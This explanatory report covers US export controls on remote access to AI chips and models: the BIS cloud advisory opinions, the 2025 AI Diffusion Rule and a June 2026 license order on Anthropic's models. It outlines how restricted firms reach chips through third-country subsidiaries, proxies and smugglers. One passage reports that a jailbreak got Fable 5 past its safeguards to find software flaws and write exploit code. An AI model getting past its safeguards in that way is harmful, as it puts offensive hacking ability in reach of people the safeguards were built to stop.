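# Export controls on remote access to frontier AI models and the use of intermediary jurisdictions

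## What export controls cover when nothing is shipped

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government license before providing certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, companies or people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. Since January 2025, the US government has also tried in several ways to control the use of these chips over a network and the use of the AI models that run on them.

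A Chinese company that cannot get a license for American chips, and that American model developers refuse to serve, could register a subsidiary in a third country and hire a few engineers there. The subsidiary could open one account with a local data center that rents out the chips by the hour and another with an American developer that sells access to its model, and pay for both through a local bank. The engineers would send data over the network and get results back, without anyone transferring a chip or sending the company a copy of the model.

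This is remote access, the use of a model or chip over a network by someone who never receives the item. The company is a restricted entity, one the government wants to keep from getting the technology. The third country is an intermediary jurisdiction, a place the company gains access through but that the control doesn't target. To avoid using its own name, the company can have another firm, called a proxy, hold the accounts for it.

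For years, US export law left most remote access unregulated. Until November 2026, it did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was because of how the law defines an export.

### Exports, transfers and licenses

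The EAR cover more than crates crossing a border. In the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes, four kinds of event matter here:

- An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Emailing a controlled file abroad counts.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. In January 2026 a European company settled with BIS for $1.5 million because its subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a blacklisted factory there, a case that appears in Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).
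- A deemed export takes place inside the United States, when someone releases technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Under the EAR, a physical item that only passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination. A chip shipped to China by way of Malaysia is therefore an export to China. Remote access doesn't fit this rule, because the chip stays in Malaysia and only the results go to China.

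Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026.

Whether an event needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS sorts items by classification number, and advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. Destination controls apply to everyone in a country. End-user controls apply to particular companies or bodies, such as those on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist. End-use controls apply to a purpose, such as use in a supercomputer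 in China, whoever the buyer is.

BIS also uses a headquarters test, which applies to a company even outside its home country. In guidance issued on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that advanced chips need a license when they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The subsidiary in the example therefore cannot have the chips delivered to its new office without a license. The test alone did not stop the subsidiary from renting the same chips from a nearby data center.

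A license permits stated transactions, and BIS can attach conditions to it. When the agency agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of one class of older AI chips to China case by case, it required buyers to disclose who would use the chips remotely and to keep unauthorized remote users out. Such conditions let BIS regulate remote use without classifying it as an export, but only where there was a licensed shipment.

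A company must comply with both the EAR and the license rules of the country where it operates, and complying with one does not excuse it from the other.

### Model weights, model access and rented chips

The example so far has lumped together things that give a company quite different powers.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file. A company that has the file can run the model on its own chips for as long as it likes, train it further, remove the refusals the developer built in, and pass the file to others. The developer cannot see any of this or take the file back. Weights are the easiest of the three to fit into export law, since sending a file abroad is a transmission. In January 2025, a BIS rule gave certain weights their own classification, 4E091. BIS never enforced the rule and has now removed the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's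 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Model access means using the running model through an app or a programming interface. The customer receives text or code and can use the model's abilities, which for the strongest models include finding unknown flaws in software. The developer keeps the weights and can log requests, refuse them, or close the account. But it cannot easily prevent the customer from saving the answers and training another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

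A customer who rents compute gets time on chips to run its own software with its own data. It can train a model from scratch and download the resulting weights, which it owns. This is the closest thing to owning the hardware. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) write that rented computing is now powerful enough to support developing frontier models, and that many firms do their leading work this way without importing any chips.

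Rented chips, public model weights and developer accounts are separate ways to access AI, and a rule about one leaves the others open. If all American developers stopped serving Chinese customers, a company with rented chips could still run any model whose weights are public, or train its own. A company with few or no chips can still use a capable model through an ordinary account.

### Why BIS held that the cloud is not an export

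In three advisory opinions issued long before the question arose for AI, BIS answered the basic question of what export controls cover when nothing is shipped. An advisory opinion is a letter telling a company how the EAR apply to facts the company has described.

In its first reply, on January 13, 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that selling computing power over the internet did not fall under the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Software or manuals that the provider sent along could still be exports, unless they were publicly available. The computing itself was a service, and the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

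The provider was also not the exporter of the results that a customer took away. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit of that export and would be the responsible party. But the EAR defines an "exporter" as a person in the United States, and this customer was abroad. Unless the customer had an American agent, it seems that nobody would meet the definition.

The letter also addresses a restriction on remote use that was already in the EAR. Companies could ship certain computers abroad without an individual license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS kept this condition for single machines but held that it did not apply to a cloud, where software moves work between many machines and nobody can tell which one a given user is on. The agency did not object to controlling remote use in principle,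 but it thought the restriction was impractical for clouds. Better record-keeping could weaken that reason.

Under the one limit that survived, Americans need a license for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, whether or not the service is an export. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the service will assist such work. But the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and a provider in that position will seldom know whether its service is being used this way.

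The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a provider's own foreign IT staff, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS concluded that a provider who is not an exporter makes no deemed export either. Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), objected that someone who shows controlled technology to a foreigner is a deemed exporter even without being an exporter, which is the point of the word "deemed". The objection looks sound, but it concerns people reading controlled files, not customers who only use a machine. The opinion also left the customer's own liability open, and there was little other guidance. Two years later, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) found that BIS was still the only one of the main US export agencies with any formal guidance on cloud computing.

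The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) extended this reasoning from raw computing power to software that people use on a server without downloading it. BIS wrote that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back, though there may be an export of technology. The company had asked in particular about restricted encryption software and foreign government users. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license if those governments used the software on a server in the United States. Of the three letters, this one comes closest to the situation of an AI model, because it concerns a foreign government that has full use of a controlled program without a license.

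The EAR has always covered some transfers over networks. Anyone who gives a foreign person the password to a folder of controlled designs needs the same authorization as they would to send the designs. Access to a hosted program is different because the user receives the program's output rather than the technology itself.

Lawyers largely agree on what the letters meant in practice. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. The firm also notes that each letter depends on its own facts, that all three address providers' duties rather than users', and that BIS never intended them as a full set of rules.

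The letters became harder to defend once the chips themselves were controlled. After 2022, a Chinese company could not receive the chips but could generally use them remotely elsewhere, and people in Washington began to speak of a "cloud loophole". BIS has since moved away from the letters gradually. In May 2025, its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), presented as an "update" to its earlier opinions, warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models might need authorization. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that this depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition is close to the limit BIS had stated in 2009.

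A June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went much further by treating access to a model as a controlled release, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. Mayer Brown also reads the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS express power over remote access, as a sign that Congress thinks the agency lacks that power. In November 2026, BIS began to require a license for chips that a supplier knows will go into data centers that provide large-scale services to companies headquartered in China. The requirement applies to the chips and their end use, so BIS did not have to declare the rental itself an export. Wiley reads the old position as surviving in a much narrower form.

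### Reasons for and against

The official case for restricting access is mainly about weapons and espionage. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things that models trained or run on such chips could support. Distillation is a separate concern because it lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without paying to develop them. Competition between states is another reason for restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the chip controls as an effort to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities.

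However, customers who lose access may switch to providers outside the United States. Partner countries may also resent being treated as suspects. BIS cited relations with them, along with the harm to American innovation, when it dropped its worldwide license system in May 2025. Tang and Tran add that every new layer of monitoring gives China more reason to rely on its own computing, which may shorten the period in which American suppliers have any leverage.

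The strength of this last argument is doubtful, partly because Tang and Tran themselves find that the renewed sale of American chips does not appear to have altered China's drive to build its own. If China wants substitutes whether or not the United States sells it chips, export controls can speed up that effort but do not cause it.

### Three questions for each case

A control can bar users based on their location, where their company is headquartered, or their nationality. The subsidiary in the example would pass a location test but fail a headquarters test. A nationality test would bar a foreign engineer at an American company but not a local employee of the Chinese parent. The seller also needs different information for each test, and some of it is hard to get quickly. When the June 2026 order applied to users who were foreign persons, Anthropic said it could not separate them at short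 notice, and it switched the models off for everyone.

The intermediary country is sometimes only a name on a form. US prosecutors allege that a Florida front company called Janford Realtor drew up fake contracts to show buyers in Malaysia and Thailand for chips that were going to China. But a data center in Malaysia can also hold its chips lawfully and rent them to a Chinese customer without anyone lying. Better policing of paperwork may deal with the first kind of case. In the second, governments have to decide whether to allow the rental at all, and the host country's government may decide differently from the US government.

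Who can detect a breach depends on whether the customer buys chips, rents them or uses a developer's model. Shipping chips creates documents, and inspectors can look for the chips at an address. ALX Solutions, a California company whose operators face charges of smuggling chips through Singapore and Malaysia, failed a BIS check in Singapore. When chips are rented, the provider is best placed to detect a breach. It meters use for billing and can cut a customer off, but it may miss a large job spread over many accounts. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if a job can run on about ten separate clusters, the threshold for scrutiny has to fall by a factor of ten, which would subject more researchers and startups to checks. A model developer can log what a customer asks for, but may know little about who is behind the account beyond a name and a means of payment.

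Sellers try to fill that gap with know-your-customer checks, verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The 2009 letter did not require a nationality check, but the limit in that letter, the 2025 policy statement and the November 2026 rule all depend on what the seller knows. What these controls can catch therefore depends largely on how much a seller must ask before it can claim not to have known.

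## The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: a license system for the whole world

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which went further than any other American measure in treating third countries as possible routes to China. It required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, then waived or relaxed the requirement for most buyers. Requiring a license by default made the controls depend less on what sellers knew about their customers. The rule took effect on January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply, and two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

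### Why BIS wanted to cover every destination

The headquarters test had applied to advanced chips since November 2023, but BIS found it insufficient. In its explanation of the rule, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the agency said Chinese companies were buying chips through "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations". In those places, sellers had to work out for themselves who owned the buyer. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes how a non-Chinese company could usually buy the same chips without a license and pass them on.

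BIS thought the danger was greater for model weights, because anyone who copies the file can send it anywhere instantly. Chinese companies had also begun renting chips in foreign data centers after the 2022 and 2023 controls made them hard to buy.

Under a worldwide license requirement, BIS would see the purchase order and the total computing power before a large shipment left, and could count what each country had received and limit the total. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets the limits as an admission that officials cannot police every data center, so they tried to reduce the number of surplus chips that might end up in China. The limits work even when nobody catches the smuggler, but they also restrict many buyers who have done nothing wrong.

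There was good reason to think chips were being diverted. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* states that smugglers had moved substantial quantities of restricted chips into China. It recommends import limits for any country, including allies, that does not uphold American controls. But it also blames "persistent enforcement failures", which supports adding inspectors at least as much as it supports a wider rule.

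### Country groups and caps

The rule sorted the world into three groups:

- **Favored countries.** There were eighteen: Canada, Australia and New Zealand; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based there could receive chips without a license once they had certified how they would use them. A Singaporean company's data center in Germany could not use this exemption, because the headquarters test applied here too.
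- **Arms-embargoed countries.** For China, Russia, Iran and the rest of Country Group D:5, plus Macau, BIS kept its presumption that it would deny a license. The same went for companies headquartered there, wherever they operated.
- **The middle group.** This was everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen.

Each country in the middle group had a cumulative cap of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, for 2025 through 2027. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s, which CSIS prices at about $1.25 billion. BIS would presume approval until its licenses for a country reached the cap, and deny applications after that. If the country's government gave the United States security assurances,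 BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent.

Buyers also had several ways around the cap. The limits below come from the regulation as archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), and the conversions into H100s come from CSIS.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary license | Buyers in a middle-group country | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
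| Low-volume exception, no license needed | Any buyer without a headquarters or parent in an embargoed country | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| National validated end user | A company that BIS had approved for one country | 1.6 billion TPP by the end of 2025, rising to 5.1 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company headquartered in the United States or a favored country | At most 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25% outside the favored countries and the United States | No fixed number |

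So the country cap did not really limit how much computing power a country could have. By 2027 a single national validated end user could own more than six times as much as all the ordinary license holders in its country combined, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that its chips would not count toward the country's cap. This pushed large buyers into a program where BIS could set conditions. An approved company could have no ties to the Chinese military and had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips. It had to vet its staff, open its records to BIS and report where its chips were. National validated end users also had to give BIS lists of their customers and show they could verify that their chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. The security annex even forbade windows in the server area. Even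 then, according to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the national allocations about a year, or one chip generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

The low-volume exception looks like the weak point. BIS would receive the buyer's certificate up to 30 days after the chips had shipped, although exporters had to give advance notice of shipments of around 200 H100s. Thirty unrelated buyers taking their full allowances in one year would together have received more chips than the country's three-year cap. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries, but a smuggler could do so through unconnected front companies. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls Conditions* (2025) reported that Anthropic asked the government to lower the threshold for this reason.

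### Closed weights and the 10^26 threshold

The rule also created the first export controls on model weights, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. The new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability. CSIS puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25, a tenth of the threshold.

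Exporting such weights required a license for every destination, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the favored countries. American and favored-country companies could still store these weights in their own data centers in most of the world, but not in embargoed countries, if the data centers met the security conditions. An American developer could therefore serve Indian customers from servers in India without giving the model to an Indian company.

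BIS also claimed authority over foreign models. Under a new foreign direct product rule, model weights trained anywhere on controlled chips were subject to the EAR and remained so after further training. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, Gibson Dunn expected few closed models above the threshold to fall outside the rule. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce it, or that foreign developers would learn that the United States claimed jurisdiction over their models.

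The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The EAR generally do not apply to published technology, and a license requirement could do little about a file already on the public internet. BIS extended this logic to closed models by setting the effective threshold at 10^26 operations or the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. Capability was judged on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says that the rule therefore does not control any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open one.

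This meant that a Chinese developer could loosen the American controls by publishing a strong enough model. That was plausible, because a week after BIS announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 model. CSIS also warned that a developer in a middle-group country could remove its own model from American jurisdiction by publishing it, which would encourage the open-source movement that China was already leading.

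### Model access and rented chips

The control on weights did not extend to using a model over a network. Under the conditions for validated end users, API access to models and the rental of chips to run them "are not prohibited". BIS added that it would prohibit them only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computing resources at home. Without that condition, a data center in Malaysia might have had to refuse a customer that one in Virginia could still serve.

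BIS restricted renting out chips for training. Validated end users and companies using the exemption for favored countries could not let a customer based outside the United States and those countries train a model that 4E091 would cover. They could fine-tune an existing model for such a customer if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in its original training. For other providers, BIS published a red flag, a warning sign that a seller must look into. Helping such a customer train a controlled model created a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad without a license and that the provider would have aided the violation. The provider should therefore ask what the customer intended to do with the weights.

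These terms, which Gibson Dunn presents as BIS's attempt to close the rental loophole, closed it only for the largest training runs. The Chinese subsidiary in the earlier example could not have rented chips from a validated data center to train a model above the threshold. It could still have trained a smaller one there, run any published model, and kept its account with an American developer, as long as it was not working for the Chinese military or intelligence services.

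### Objections from allies and industry

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy, were in the middle group, as were Greece and Portugal. Rhodium noted that this split the European Union's internal market. CSIS infers that Washington wanted partners whose controls on re-exporting chips mirrored its own, and that otherwise dependable allies did not qualify if they lacked the capacity or the will to enforce such controls. That test makes sense for a rule about diversion, but it implied that the United States did not trust friendly governments' customs and licensing offices.

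Malaysia stood to lose the most from the rule. CSIS cites projections that the country's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. The American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put Oracle over the 7 percent limit for a single country. But ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysia's capacity by 2027, a clear example of what BIS was worried about.

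CSIS also argues that the caps would tighten as chips improved, since the TPP of 50,000 H100s equals that of only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s. This overstates the tightening, because the 13,000 GB300s would do about the same amount of work. But a capped country's computing power would have shrunk relative to that of the leading developers, whose clusters had no cap.

The broader objection was that the rule would weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* made this case about chips. The Cato Institute made it about models in a public comment, arguing that developers need users worldwide because usage data feeds their research. CSIS thought middle-group countries were more likely to build a modest set of their own AI technologies and gradually move out of American control than to defect to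 China.

Defenders replied that the caps would affect only a few countries, since over half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was there or in favored countries. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to compete is quite different from telling it that it was never going to win. The defenders' argument also weakens the case for the caps. If most countries would never reach their caps, the limits would do them little harm but would also prevent little diversion there. Any benefit would have to come from places like Malaysia, where the caps would do the most harm.

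Anthropic defended the rule on other grounds. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called the American lead in computing power essential to national security and argued for tightening the rule. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reported that Nvidia, which sells the chips, publicly attacked this position. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. A stronger defense, which CSIS acknowledges, is that offending the middle group may be acceptable if human-level AI is only two or three years away. Losing those countries' cooperation is a greater concern if the contest lasts longer.

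### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It was still concerned about diversion, and on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the rule, it also issued guidance on spotting chips bound for China through third countries. This put the burden back on sellers to notice suspicious buyers. WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025) links the guidance to growing evidence of evasion. The think tank FDD (2025) criticized the timing, pointing to allegations that DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia components through smugglers.

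The replacement was slow to arrive. BIS sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

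The Diffusion Rule, which was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying through third countries, had moved the license requirement for companies headquartered in China from one part of the EAR to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Until then, some exporters were unsure whether they needed a license to sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

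BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, as part of its new rule on overseas data centers. It removed 4E091 and several of the license exceptions, as Morrison Foerster notes.

For the eighteen months in between, a non-Chinese company in most middle-group countries could buy any number of advanced chips without a license. Exports to countries that had required a license before 2025, including some in the Middle East, still required one, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. BIS did not count what each country received or collect customer lists from validated data centers. A provider could rent out chips for a training run of any size, unless it knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporting closed weights no longer required a license based on the model's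 capability, though sanctions and controls on particular users still applied.

The rule had never covered model access, so dropping it did not affect that access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two models in June 2026 through a directive to a single company.

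## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In a letter dated June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and most users did not get Fable 5 back until July 1.

The order did not distinguish between China and Canada. In effect, it treated every foreigner as someone a hostile intelligence service might use to reach the models.

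### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work under its Project Glasswing program. According to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald, the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch.

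Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about what happened next, and Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

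Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a license for specified transactions. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick cited the laws he was using and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

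Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

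### Screening by nationality

For individuals, the order depended on nationality. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers any company incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A network address and a payment card can indicate where someone is and where they bank, but not their citizenship. When the customer is a business, the developer may see only the company's account, not the employees using it.

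The order also affected Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A nationality test is also a poor way to find restricted entities. It would have barred the Chinese subsidiary in the earlier example, along with every local bank, hospital and university in the country where it operated. But an American citizen who held an account on the subsidiary's behalf would have passed. So would a company that a Chinese parent had incorporated in Delaware, as long as the people using the model were Americans.

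The June 26 letter avoided the difficulty by approving organizations instead of individuals. Anthropic could check a customer's name against a list without considering the nationality of the customer's employees. That is practical for a few dozen or a few hundred organizations, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify which users are foreign, a similar future order would cut off foreigners but not Americans. This would reduce the damage in the United States, but the order might last longer because fewer American customers would press the government to end it.

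### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Miami Herald quotes an export control expert as saying the department had never used this power. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries.

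Both grounds assume that export law covers the models. The 2018 act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". The design of a missile engine easily fits this definition because it is information needed to make one. Mayer Brown found that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before such systems existed.

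Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would affect only the foreign employees who work with the weights.

Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could count as technology. If an answer contains information needed to build or use a hacking tool that the EAR already control, giving that answer to a foreigner might be an export. This theory comes closest to the government's concern. Under it, the government also wouldn't have to prove that the user received the model, since the user clearly receives the answer.

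However, this argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with hacking, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter named the two models, not their outputs, and that answers nobody has requested yet can hardly have been released.

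On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether he had completed the interagency review and public notice that they read section 4817 as requiring before the department identifies an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He explained that is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a good answer for section 744.22(b), which provides for such letters, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires.

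### Is answering a query a "release"?

Even if a model counts as technology, a license requirement applies only if Anthropic exports the model. The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners inside the United States, which would be a deemed export. Under the BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing, someone who merely uses a program on a server causes neither an export nor a deemed export.

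Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 BIS rule to support that view. In the rule, the agency explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

The government's best response is probably that distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without receiving the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

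Harvard Law Review answers by comparing a model's replies to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, the chance of distillation should not make a reply a release.

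This comparison applies only to users inside the United States, since sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. It also understates the government's concern, because someone who distills a model may need only a copy of its abilities, not the original. But distillation takes an enormous number of queries. That risk could justify limits on query volume or on suspicious accounts, but it is hard to see how it makes a few questions from one programmer a release.

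Harvard Law Review suggests another possible defense for Anthropic, that the EAR exempt software already widely disseminated. This defense is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if using Fable 5 over a network does not transfer the software, then selling that use to millions of people does not disseminate it.

### Can a rule about named countries support a worldwide ban?

Section 744.22 covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in EAR groups E:1 and E:2. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security allows the agency to require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of any item subject to the EAR. According to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22*, there must be an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in one of those countries.

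The mention of diversion gives the government an argument for requiring licenses beyond the listed countries, because the list limits where the danger comes from but not where the export goes. If Russian intelligence could use Fable 5 through an account in Germany, BIS could argue that access from Germany needs a license too. BIS used the same reasoning to control chips going to Malaysia.

The argument has no limit, because any foreigner with an account could in principle share it or pass on the answers. If that possibility is enough, the list of countries and the word "specific" have no effect. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

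The department's second letter weakens the case for the first. According to Axios, after the department evaluated the "diversion risks", Lutnick decided on June 26 that appropriate safeguards were in place. He then exempted the foreign employees of approved organizations. If the risk depends on the organization and its safeguards, the department could have assessed those before barring everyone.

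Another part of the 2018 act might have been a better fit. It directs the president to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services, as well as their exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the EAR to carry this out. A control on activities would not depend on calling a model's reply an export. But it would apply only to users with some link to those services, and Anthropic would have had to identify them.

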